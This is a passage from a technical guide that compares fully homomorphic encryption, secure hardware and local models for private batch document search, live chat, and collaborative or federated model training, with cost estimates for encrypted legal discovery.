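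**Batch document work.** Secure hardware is the default, or a local model if an open one is good enough. FHE is affordable when the documents are few and valuable. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest legal discovery, in which a law firm searches a client's files for relevant documents. Searching 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, cut into 128-token pieces, with BERT-Base on Cerium takes about 6,100 GPU-hours, or around $25,000 at $4 an hour. Without encryption, the same search takes about an hour on one GPU. A firm might pay $25,000 in a major lawsuit, but it should first test whether the model still finds the right documents when it processes only about 100 words at a time.

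For **live chat**, secure hardware or a local model is a better choice than FHE, which is too slow and costs about half a dollar per short answer. Someone whose prompts must stay hidden from an attacker with physical access to the server should use a local model, even if it is weaker.

A few organisations training a model together can encrypt the whole update with additive HE, or with a lattice scheme at small parameters, and split the key among themselves. They don't need a GPU for this. Running the aggregator on secure hardware also works and lets it decrypt updates and filter out poisoned ones, but the group then has to trust the chip makers too.

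**Federated training among many phones.** Cancelling masks are the better choice unless the company running the server must not see the average. In that case HE makes sense, but someone has to find a group of reliable key holders who will stay online to decrypt the result.
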